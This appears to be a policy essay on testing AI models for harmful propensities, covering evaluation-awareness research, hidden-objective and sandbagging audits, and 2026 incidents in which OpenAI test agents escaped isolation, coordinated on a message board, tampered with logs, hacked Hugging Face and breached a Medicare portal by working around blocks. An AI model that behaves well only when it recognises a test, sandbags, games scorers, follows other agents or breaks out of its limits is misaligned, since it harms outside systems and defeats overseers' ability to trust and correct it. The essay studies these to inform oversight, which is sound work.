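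These requirements come closer to assessing a system's values than anything in the regimes for hiring tools, medical devices or bank models. How much they achieve depends partly on enforcement. Providers may show compliance without following the Code, and the Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. When the rules took effect in August 2025, the signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety chapter, and Meta had refused to sign.

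Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to request information, demand access to models and order recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Commission enforces the Act, which requires providers to evaluate models and reduce systemic risks but doesn't include the Code's list of propensities. If a company had never tested for lawlessness, the Commission would have to argue that the company's whole assessment of systemic risk was inadequate.

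### What a propensity test measures

In a propensity test, researchers give a model an opportunity to do something wrong, such as deceive someone, exceed its instructions or resist correction, and count how often it does so. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* describes a typical set-up, in which researchers give the model a goal and access to tools or sensitive information, then introduce conflicting instructions, a threat of shutdown or a chance to evade oversight.

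Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, has developed several such scenarios and used them with OpenAI. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a March 2026 post on OpenAI's alignment research blog, describes four of them roughly as follows.

| Scenario | What the model could do wrong |
|---|---|
| It has to record measurements that exceed a required limit | Falsify the log to avoid a penalty |
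| It gets a programming task that nobody could complete | Claim to have completed it |
| It learns that a high test score would lead developers to remove some of its abilities | Answer questions wrongly on purpose |
| It answers a private survey about its future powers, then has to give a safety board a copy | Change its answers in the copy |

Suppose a model falsifies the log in 12 of 400 runs, or 3%. If the runs are independent, the 95% confidence interval is about 1.7% to 5.2%. This result supports the claim that the model sometimes falsifies records in this situation. If another model does so in 80 of 400 runs, the test also supports a comparison between the two models.

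It doesn't give the rate of falsification in real use, which also depends on how often the opportunity comes up:

P(falsifies) = P(opportunity) × P(falsifies | opportunity)

If the opportunity arises in 1 of 10,000 tasks, a model with a 3% propensity to falsify logs will falsify three logs per million tasks. The test measures only the propensity, and only for one version of the opportunity. The instructions in the log scenario also push the model hard towards a goal, so the result shows how it behaves under pressure. CSIS warns that findings from such staged conditions are easy to misread.

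Researchers can learn more by changing one detail at a time. In the test-score scenario, they also ran a version in which a low score would block deployment. If a model does badly only when a high score would have a bad consequence for it, inability is a poor explanation. The Bank of Italy's experiment with customers' money likewise varied the strictness of regulation.

### How well models recognise tests

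These tests assume that a model acts as it would in real use. In 2025 Needham and colleagues were the first to measure systematically whether models can tell tests from real use. They asked nine leading models to classify 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources as one or the other. The best AUC, the measure used for the sepsis alerts, was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents at work.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) updated the method in *EvalDetectBench*. They collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use, then asked each model up to five questions about each transcript, such as whether the conversation seemed to have developed naturally. Each transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. They chose the questions separately for each model, because questions that worked well with one model could work little better than chance with another.

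Across 12 models, the AUC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. In each of the three commercial families (Anthropic, Google and OpenAI), the newest model tested did best.

These figures measure what models can do when asked directly, and a model at work might never consider whether it is being tested. Models also often mistake real use for a test. In a side experiment with transcripts of real coding work, six models answered "test" 41% of the time when Claude Opus 4.5 had done the work and 60% of the time when a Gemini model had. A model that behaved well whenever it suspected a test would therefore also behave well in some real work.

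Models' written reasoning provides evidence of what they consider without being asked. In the joint research by Apollo and OpenAI, an experimental stage of training for OpenAI's o3 used reinforcement learning to improve the model's abilities and included no alignment tests. During this stage, the share of runs in which the model mentioned that it might be in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%. On tests of ability, the share stayed at zero.

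Li and colleagues cite a larger increase at Anthropic, from 20% to 80% over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Hobbhahn, a researcher at Apollo, adds in his 2025 talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that Claude Opus 4.5 reached a similar level even though Anthropic had trained it differently. He expects other developers who use reinforcement learning to see the same thing.

Such counts are a lower limit, because a model can recognise a test without writing it down. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that explicit mentions of being tested were extremely rare in its own experiments, but cautions that the true rate may be higher. Even written reasoning can be hard to interpret. The o3 training versions increasingly used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whoever might be checking their work, which OpenAI noticed only through extensive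 manual review.

### What this does to a clean record

The 3/n bound on a failure rate assumes that a system behaves the same way in testing and in deployment. Suppose instead that a model recognises a share a of its test runs and always behaves well in those, while in deployment it acts as it does in the remaining runs. Only (1 − a)n of the n clean runs then provide evidence, so the 95% upper bound becomes

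p ≈ 3 / ((1 − a)n)

For 3,000 clean runs, the results are as follows.

| Share of runs recognised as tests | Runs that provide evidence | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3,000 | 0.10% |
| 20.6% | 2,382 | 0.13% |
| 90% | 300 | 1.0% |
| 100% | 0 | None |

The formula treats recognition as random, which is why awareness in a fifth of runs seems to do little damage. If the model recognised only the runs that gave it a real opportunity for harm, and all of them, the other 2,382 would show nothing about how it handles such an opportunity. The o3 figures suggest that recognition isn't random, since o3 mentioned alignment tests only in scenarios that tempted it to misbehave and never in tests of ability.

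Nobody knows the exact value of *a* either. Hobbhahn points out that if a model voices awareness in 20% of runs, testers have to ask "how trustworthy are the remaining 80%".

### Does awareness change behaviour?

A model can notice that it is in a test and still act as it would anywhere else. Some results support this, because misconduct should have fallen if awareness simply made models behave well. In the survey scenario, the o3 training versions reasoned more and more about oversight, but their rate of misconduct ended close to where it had started. In the scenario with the test score, reasoning about oversight or grading rose from 23.5% to 54.5% of runs between the end of that training stage and the final model, and deliberate underperformance rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

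Researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme made tests more realistic by giving an automated auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code to build its scenarios from. This raised the scenarios' average "realism win rate" from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the rate at which models cheated on tasks didn't change significantly. The result is somewhat reassuring about cheating, but less so about misconduct that a model has more reason to hide.

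Experiments that directly alter a model's awareness of being tested suggest that this awareness can reduce misconduct. Hobbhahn describes how Apollo and OpenAI removed passages that mentioned being tested from a model's reasoning, then let the model continue. Covert misconduct increased. It decreased when they inserted such passages into reasoning that had none. Anthropic suppressed internal features of Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests less often and, in some cases, misbehaved more.

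These experiments are better evidence than comparisons between training stages, because training changes many things besides awareness. But suppressing a feature linked to fake content may affect more than the model's belief that it is in a test, and Hobbhahn accepts that questions about causation remain. Editing the passages also changed the model's behaviour only partly. He suggests that the model may have several goals, or that deleting the visible passages didn't remove the underlying awareness.

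*Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* summarises a study by the AI company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute, in which models voiced awareness of being tested in about 3% to 6% of runs and refused harmful requests 3 to 18 percentage points more often in those runs. Even at the top of both ranges, this would raise the overall refusal rate by only about one percentage point. The true effect could be larger if models often recognise tests without saying so, or smaller if the most obviously artificial requests are also the easiest to refuse.

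Models don't always behave better when they recognise that they are being tested. Li and colleagues note that a model may behave worse in a simulation because it realises its actions there have no consequences. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) counted how often models recognised a test of their preferences and then chose against what they had been told the grader wanted. This was rare in the o3 training versions and markedly more common in GPT-5.5, but only in one version of the set-up.

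The studies suggest that awareness of being tested affects current models in some tests and has little effect in others. This is much weaker than the effect Cohen and his co-authors predict for very advanced agents, which would pass any test they recognised. But because the size and direction of the effect vary, a regulator can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount from every score.

The log scenario shows how difficult this could be for the AI Office. Falsification fell from 95.2% of runs at the end of o3's experimental training stage to 0.7% at release. Reasoning about oversight or grading fell from 54.9% to 2.7% over the same period. OpenAI says the model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or may have learned not to write down its reasoning about the test, and that the company is still working on ways to distinguish the two.

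Training a model not to mention tests could make the problem harder to see without solving it. Providers would do better to report how often a model recognised each test and how the result changed when they suppressed or inserted that recognition. The AI Office could request this under the Code's requirement of external validity. Providers can also compare tests with real conversations. In samples of its traffic, OpenAI confirmed reasoning about oversight or grading in about 0.01% of internal coding conversations and 0.03% of ChatGPT's replies.

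### An audit for a hidden objective

Propensity tests work only for tendencies that somebody has thought to test. In 2025 Anthropic tested whether auditors could discover a model's objective without knowing what to look for. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, Anthropic's researchers spent several months training the model to pursue an objective and conceal it when questioned.

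*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) explains that the objective was to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score an AI model's replies during training in place of a person. For instance, if a reward model scored replies higher when they recommended bottled water, a model with this objective would recommend bottled water whether or not that helped the user.

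Four teams investigated without knowing the objective.

| Teams | Access | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Three | The model's weights and samples of its training data | All found the objective |
| One | Only the API, to send messages and read replies | Didn't find it, despite extensive efforts |

Success depended heavily on the training data, as Rao and colleagues noted in their report on monitoring. Maxim AI's *When AI Snitches*, a blog post by a company that sells AI testing tools, reports that the successful teams found documents about the flaws that Anthropic had planted in that data. The team with only API access had no such documents, and the model would not reveal its objective. That team could have noticed odd recommendations, but each would have looked like a harmless habit, and the model's replies did not explain what the habits had in common.

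The evidence comes from one model with one planted objective, and only one team worked with restricted access, so that team's skill or luck may have affected the result. Anthropic had written the objective into documents that auditors could search for. No such document would have explained ChatGPT's flattery, so training data might be less helpful for finding a tendency that developed by accident. But an accidental tendency may be easier to find if nobody has trained the model to hide it.

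*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* later described an AI agent that took on the same challenge and won 42% of the time. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as deferring to users or secret loyalty to a country. They had an AI agent investigate each model repeatedly and counted a success if any of its ten guesses was right.

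The agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary conversation alone and in 58% with its best method. In that method, a second AI model wrote many passages of plain text, outside the usual chat format, and the model under investigation continued them. This doesn't require the model's weights, and it did better than any tool that examined the model's internals. The result qualifies the findings of the 2025 exercise, because evaluators can find a lot without access to the internals, although they may need the developer's permission to use a model without the chat format.

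Success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the behaviour into the model. When they used documents that described the behaviour, as in the 2025 exercise, the best method succeeded more than 80% of the time. When they used example conversations and then trained the model thoroughly not to confess, the advantage over ordinary conversation largely disappeared. Tendencies that arise in normal training come from examples and rewards more often than from descriptions, so these harder cases may be more realistic.

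Auditors with access to a model's internals can also miss deliberate underperformance. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on some tests, and another team tried to identify those two. After 160 hours with transcripts, prompts and probes of the models' internals, the auditors had classified only one of the five correctly. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they classified two correctly.

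Training on a single correct example of a test question restored the full performance of both underperforming models. It sometimes improved the honest models too, so it was a poor way to tell the underperforming models from the honest ones. The Code names this kind of training among the techniques that testers can use to bring out a model's abilities. It is much less useful for testing propensities, because training a model on an example of honest record-keeping could change the tendency that the testers want to measure.

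Outside evaluators therefore depend more on their level of access when they test for propensities. The Code entitles them to see training data and the model's internal activity only "as appropriate", and the provider is the first to judge what is appropriate. A provider that offered only an API would give them the same access as the team that failed.

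## AI agents that exceeded their authority in 2026

Developers test models before release partly so that any misconduct happens where it can't hurt anyone. In June and July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got into the computers of an Australian government agency and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without authorisation.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent attacks a practice program to obtain a hidden answer. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and without internet access. It ran them with fewer safeguards than its products have. Most of the trouble came from a research model that OpenAI never planned to release.

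OpenAI reports that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some tasks may have no solution. The agents rarely gave up. They found ways out of their isolation and set up a message board, where they shared discoveries and divided up the work. Of the tasks they discussed there, 93% were among the 198 unsolved ones. By 11 July agents had broken into Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data.

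OpenAI asked two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate the agents' behaviour. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used the board between 7 and 13 July. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, they exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and 700 of them took part in the attack.

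Within four hours the agents had a cheat that worked on every task. They then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept it, and some tried to tamper with logs. METR concluded that the attack's main apparent aim was to learn how the scorer worked. Fortune (2026) had instead reported in July that the agents were looking for answers to the test.

Protecting a test's answers and protecting its scoring method require different precautions. These agents carried on after getting the answers because they had read a published description of the test and believed that a correct answer alone wouldn't pass. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't make the extra check they expected, so the attack did not improve their scores. Even if OpenAI had secured every answer, agents could still have tried to find out how it was scoring them.

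The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, unpaid. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. Agents had begun leaving each other messages in May, during training, so METR's findings are better evidence of what the agents were trying to do in July than of how they acquired the tendency. According to noze, 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed, so an agent's log isn't always a reliable record of what it did. A commenter on the report's page on the forum LessWrong, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, wanted AI companies to give outsiders the kind of access that American air-crash investigators get.

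Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's own alarm followed on 19 July, and the company connected the two events a day later. Willison (2026) writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some access credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI told the public on 21 July, ten days after the break-in.

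OpenAI could have known about the problem much earlier. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent use the message board and reach the internet. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage. Security staff repaired the affected system, but the people in charge didn't know about the board, and testing resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several such signs.

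### The Medicare portal

The Australian case began on 18 June, when OpenAI's researchers had an agent look for information on public spending on medicines. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a statistics portal that the agency Services Australia runs for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.

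The agent got into the portal without authorisation, read public and non-public files, and left a small test file on the server. The non-public material included aggregate statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patient records. In the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), Anthony Albanese said the agent "didn't accept no for an answer" and worked around repeated blocks.

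| Event | Date | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI discovers the breach | 11 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia | 10 September | 84 |
| Services Australia reads the email | 11 September | 85 |
| Albanese tells the public | 24 September | 98 |

Services Australia had not noticed the breach. OpenAI found it while searching the records of billions of past training and evaluation runs for misconduct. OpenAI told the agency 30 days later, in an email to a mailbox for security tips from the public, and attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts". TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* names three other Australian public bodies whose systems the agent may have affected.

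The Medicare breach was a failure in testing, like the attack on Hugging Face, although early coverage could give the impression that a customer's agent had gone wrong. In a statement quoted in ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, OpenAI said the activity took place in "an internal evaluation", and Information Age reports that the agent lacked the usual safeguards of public models. Neither case shows that the safeguards on OpenAI's products failed, because those safeguards weren't in place.

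The Medicare case may still be better evidence of how agents would behave at work, because that agent was working on a research question that any customer might ask. The ExploitGym agents had instructions to attack something and attacked the wrong target.

### Rules for products, agents under test

The regimes for high-risk systems, medical devices and bank models mostly cover systems that have a stated purpose and that somebody wants to sell or use. These agents had not reached that stage. The EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market, except for trials in real-world conditions. The Medicare task was closer to such a trial because it used the live internet, but the website was Australian, and research on health spending isn't on the Act's high-risk list. The Act's accuracy rules did not apply, so the complaint that they fit agents badly is not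 relevant here.

The EU's code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, probably does not cover a research model that the company never meant to put on the market. The code is more relevant to GPT-5.6 Sol, a product model whose agents also copied some of Hugging Face's private data. NIST's framework could have applied to both tests, but only if OpenAI chose to follow it. American bank guidance excludes agentic AI, so it would not have applied even if a bank had run the tests.

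Australian law already prohibits computer intrusion, but HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the agent broke no current law. The police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, so this reading of the law remains untested. OpenAI also had no clear duty to tell anyone. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* says that OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to the Australian parliament that companies could decide whether to notify.

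### Weak controls or a determined agent

One account of these incidents is that OpenAI left its controls off. For its products and much of its internal work, OpenAI runs programs that read a model's written reasoning and raise an alarm at signs of misconduct, but they weren't running on the Hugging Face tests. OpenAI says the current version of these programs would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. It also built a new test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym. The model's tendency to do so could fall more than 100-fold when it had ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software.

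If that is right, nobody needed to know what the agents favoured. A test environment with no route to the internet would have protected Hugging Face from any agent, whatever its aims. However, the figures come from OpenAI, which improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident. The monitors may therefore miss attacks that differ from that one.

OpenAI had controls, including an isolated environment that it had tested, but the agents got past them by combining previously unknown flaws in that environment. When OpenAI reviewed the research model's training, it found that elaborate cheating had become more common during one training run and that the training had rewarded it. The agents had therefore learned to look for ways around obstacles before they encountered the controls.

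The agents behaved differently from one another, which is evidence for this view. Some read the message board, called the attack unethical and left. Others took steps to stop the transfer of private data. One paused because it doubted that it was allowed to attack an outside company, then continued when another agent, which had no authority to approve anything, told it to go ahead. All of them worked under much the same restrictions, so the restrictions can't explain why some took part and others refused.

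Agents can do a lot of damage without malice, simply by treating a limit as one more problem to solve. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical report, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and described it as fairly cautious while it mapped out what it could do.

A simple calculation shows how the two explanations fit together. Let s be the chance that an agent looks for a way past its limits and f the chance that it finds one if it looks. If n agents act independently, then

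P(at least one gets out) = 1 − (1 − s·f)ⁿ

With 1,200 agents and some invented starting values, the results are as follows.

| | s | f | Chance that at least one gets out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10% | 1% | 70% |
| Stronger controls | 10% | 0.1% | 11% |
| Agents more inclined to respect limits | 1% | 1% | 11% |
| Both | 1% | 0.1% | 1.2% |

The two improvements help equally, and making both works far better than making only one. The real agents weren't independent, because once one found a way out, the message board let the others copy it, so a single success could become hundreds. More capable models will also tend to raise f because they are better at finding flaws, so a developer that relies only on controls has to keep strengthening those controls.

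Better controls would probably have prevented both incidents. The attack on Hugging Face needed a route to the internet that the agents were never supposed to have. The Medicare agent is a harder case because its task required internet access. OpenAI could have monitored it more closely or limited it to approved websites, but customers often want research agents because they can look anywhere. With such agents, much depends on what they do when a website refuses a request.

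### Staying in scope as a condition of release

OpenAI has changed its training as well as its controls. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, it now requires monitoring of their written reasoning in all evaluations and all training with tools. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

OpenAI's changes to training target the agents' dispositions. The company is expanding its use of programs that score how an agent completed a task as well as whether it did, and that reward agents for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. It is also building exercises that teach models to distrust instructions from anyone without authority, and to keep to their original task and permissions when they find exposed credentials or when other agents try to persuade them otherwise.

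In September, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, according to the Reuters story *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The company withheld the model because of how it tended to behave, whereas in April 2025 it had released a flattering model despite its testers' doubts.

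If testers had scored the Medicare agent only on how much spending data it collected, the non-public files might have raised its score. A scope test needs a second measurement. Testers write down what the agent may do, give it a task that would be easier to finish by exceeding those limits, and count how often it exceeds them.

Such a test avoids many disputes about whose values an assistant should have. A company can define an agent's authority without settling any moral questions, much as the OCC suggests banks define an agent's purpose. Testers still have to distinguish overstepping from resourcefulness. When the health institute refused its request, the agent would have been right to look for published figures elsewhere. An agent that gave up at the first obstacle would never exceed its authority, but few people would want to use it. The test also has to include blocked tasks that have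 a legitimate solution, and penalise agents that don't look for it.

An agent with a perfect result on these tests could still do harm within its permissions, as the loan assistant could, or stay in scope only when it recognises a test. OpenAI ran the tests itself and decided what counted as reliable enough, and no rule required it to withhold the model.

### Australia's planned duties

Australia has gone furthest in turning these incidents into proposals for law. Albanese set up a taskforce in September and referred the Medicare case to a parliamentary committee on AI. In October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a hearing in Sydney that the company's response had not been good enough, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026). He said OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests, which had allowed it to tell the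 New South Wales government about another unauthorised access within 48 hours. That is far faster than the earlier 84 days, but an agent had still entered a system without permission. Anthropic told the hearing that it had searched hundreds of millions of conversation logs and found no similar cases on Australian sites.

On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of the taskforce's review but did not publish the review's findings. Albanese announced mandatory reporting by AI companies and a regulator that could impose significant penalties and evaluate models independently. The recommendations are more tentative. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes one recommendation, that the government "consider" compulsory, time-limited reporting, including of "misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents". EconoTimes' *Australia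 Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendations create no new duty and set no start date. On 1 December, Information Age still described dedicated legislation as a plan for 2027.

Another recommendation is that officials explore a criminal offence of "failure to prevent". It would apply when a model engages in harmful conduct and the company that developed it "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm". Prosecutors could focus on the company's precautions without proving that the model intended anything, which is close to what Ayres and Balkin recommend. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, wants to rule out the argument "that someone didn't know the computer was loaded". A developer that had never tested whether its agents stay in scope might struggle to show that it took reasonable steps, especially now that OpenAI has held back a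 model over such tests.

The reporting duty would depend on how the government defines misaligned behaviour, and Infobae notes that its announcement doesn't. An agent inside a closed government portal would clearly qualify. An assistant that recommends slightly larger loans than its bank intended might also qualify under a broad definition, but the bank could report it only after noticing the problem. The review also asked officials to explore protections for companies that report near misses, since these reports could reveal such tendencies before they do much harm.

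Reports of this kind would describe what an agent did, but not necessarily why. Soon after the Hugging Face attack became public, METR urged companies to record all such incidents and investigate the "motives" behind the most serious ones, including how training and deployment had produced those motives. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR would ideally have independent researchers do this work, or at least review it. Such an investigation would assess the agent's values after the harm, but it could still help prevent the next incident, since a developer that thinks its agents were stealing answers will take different precautions from one that knows they were studying the scorer.
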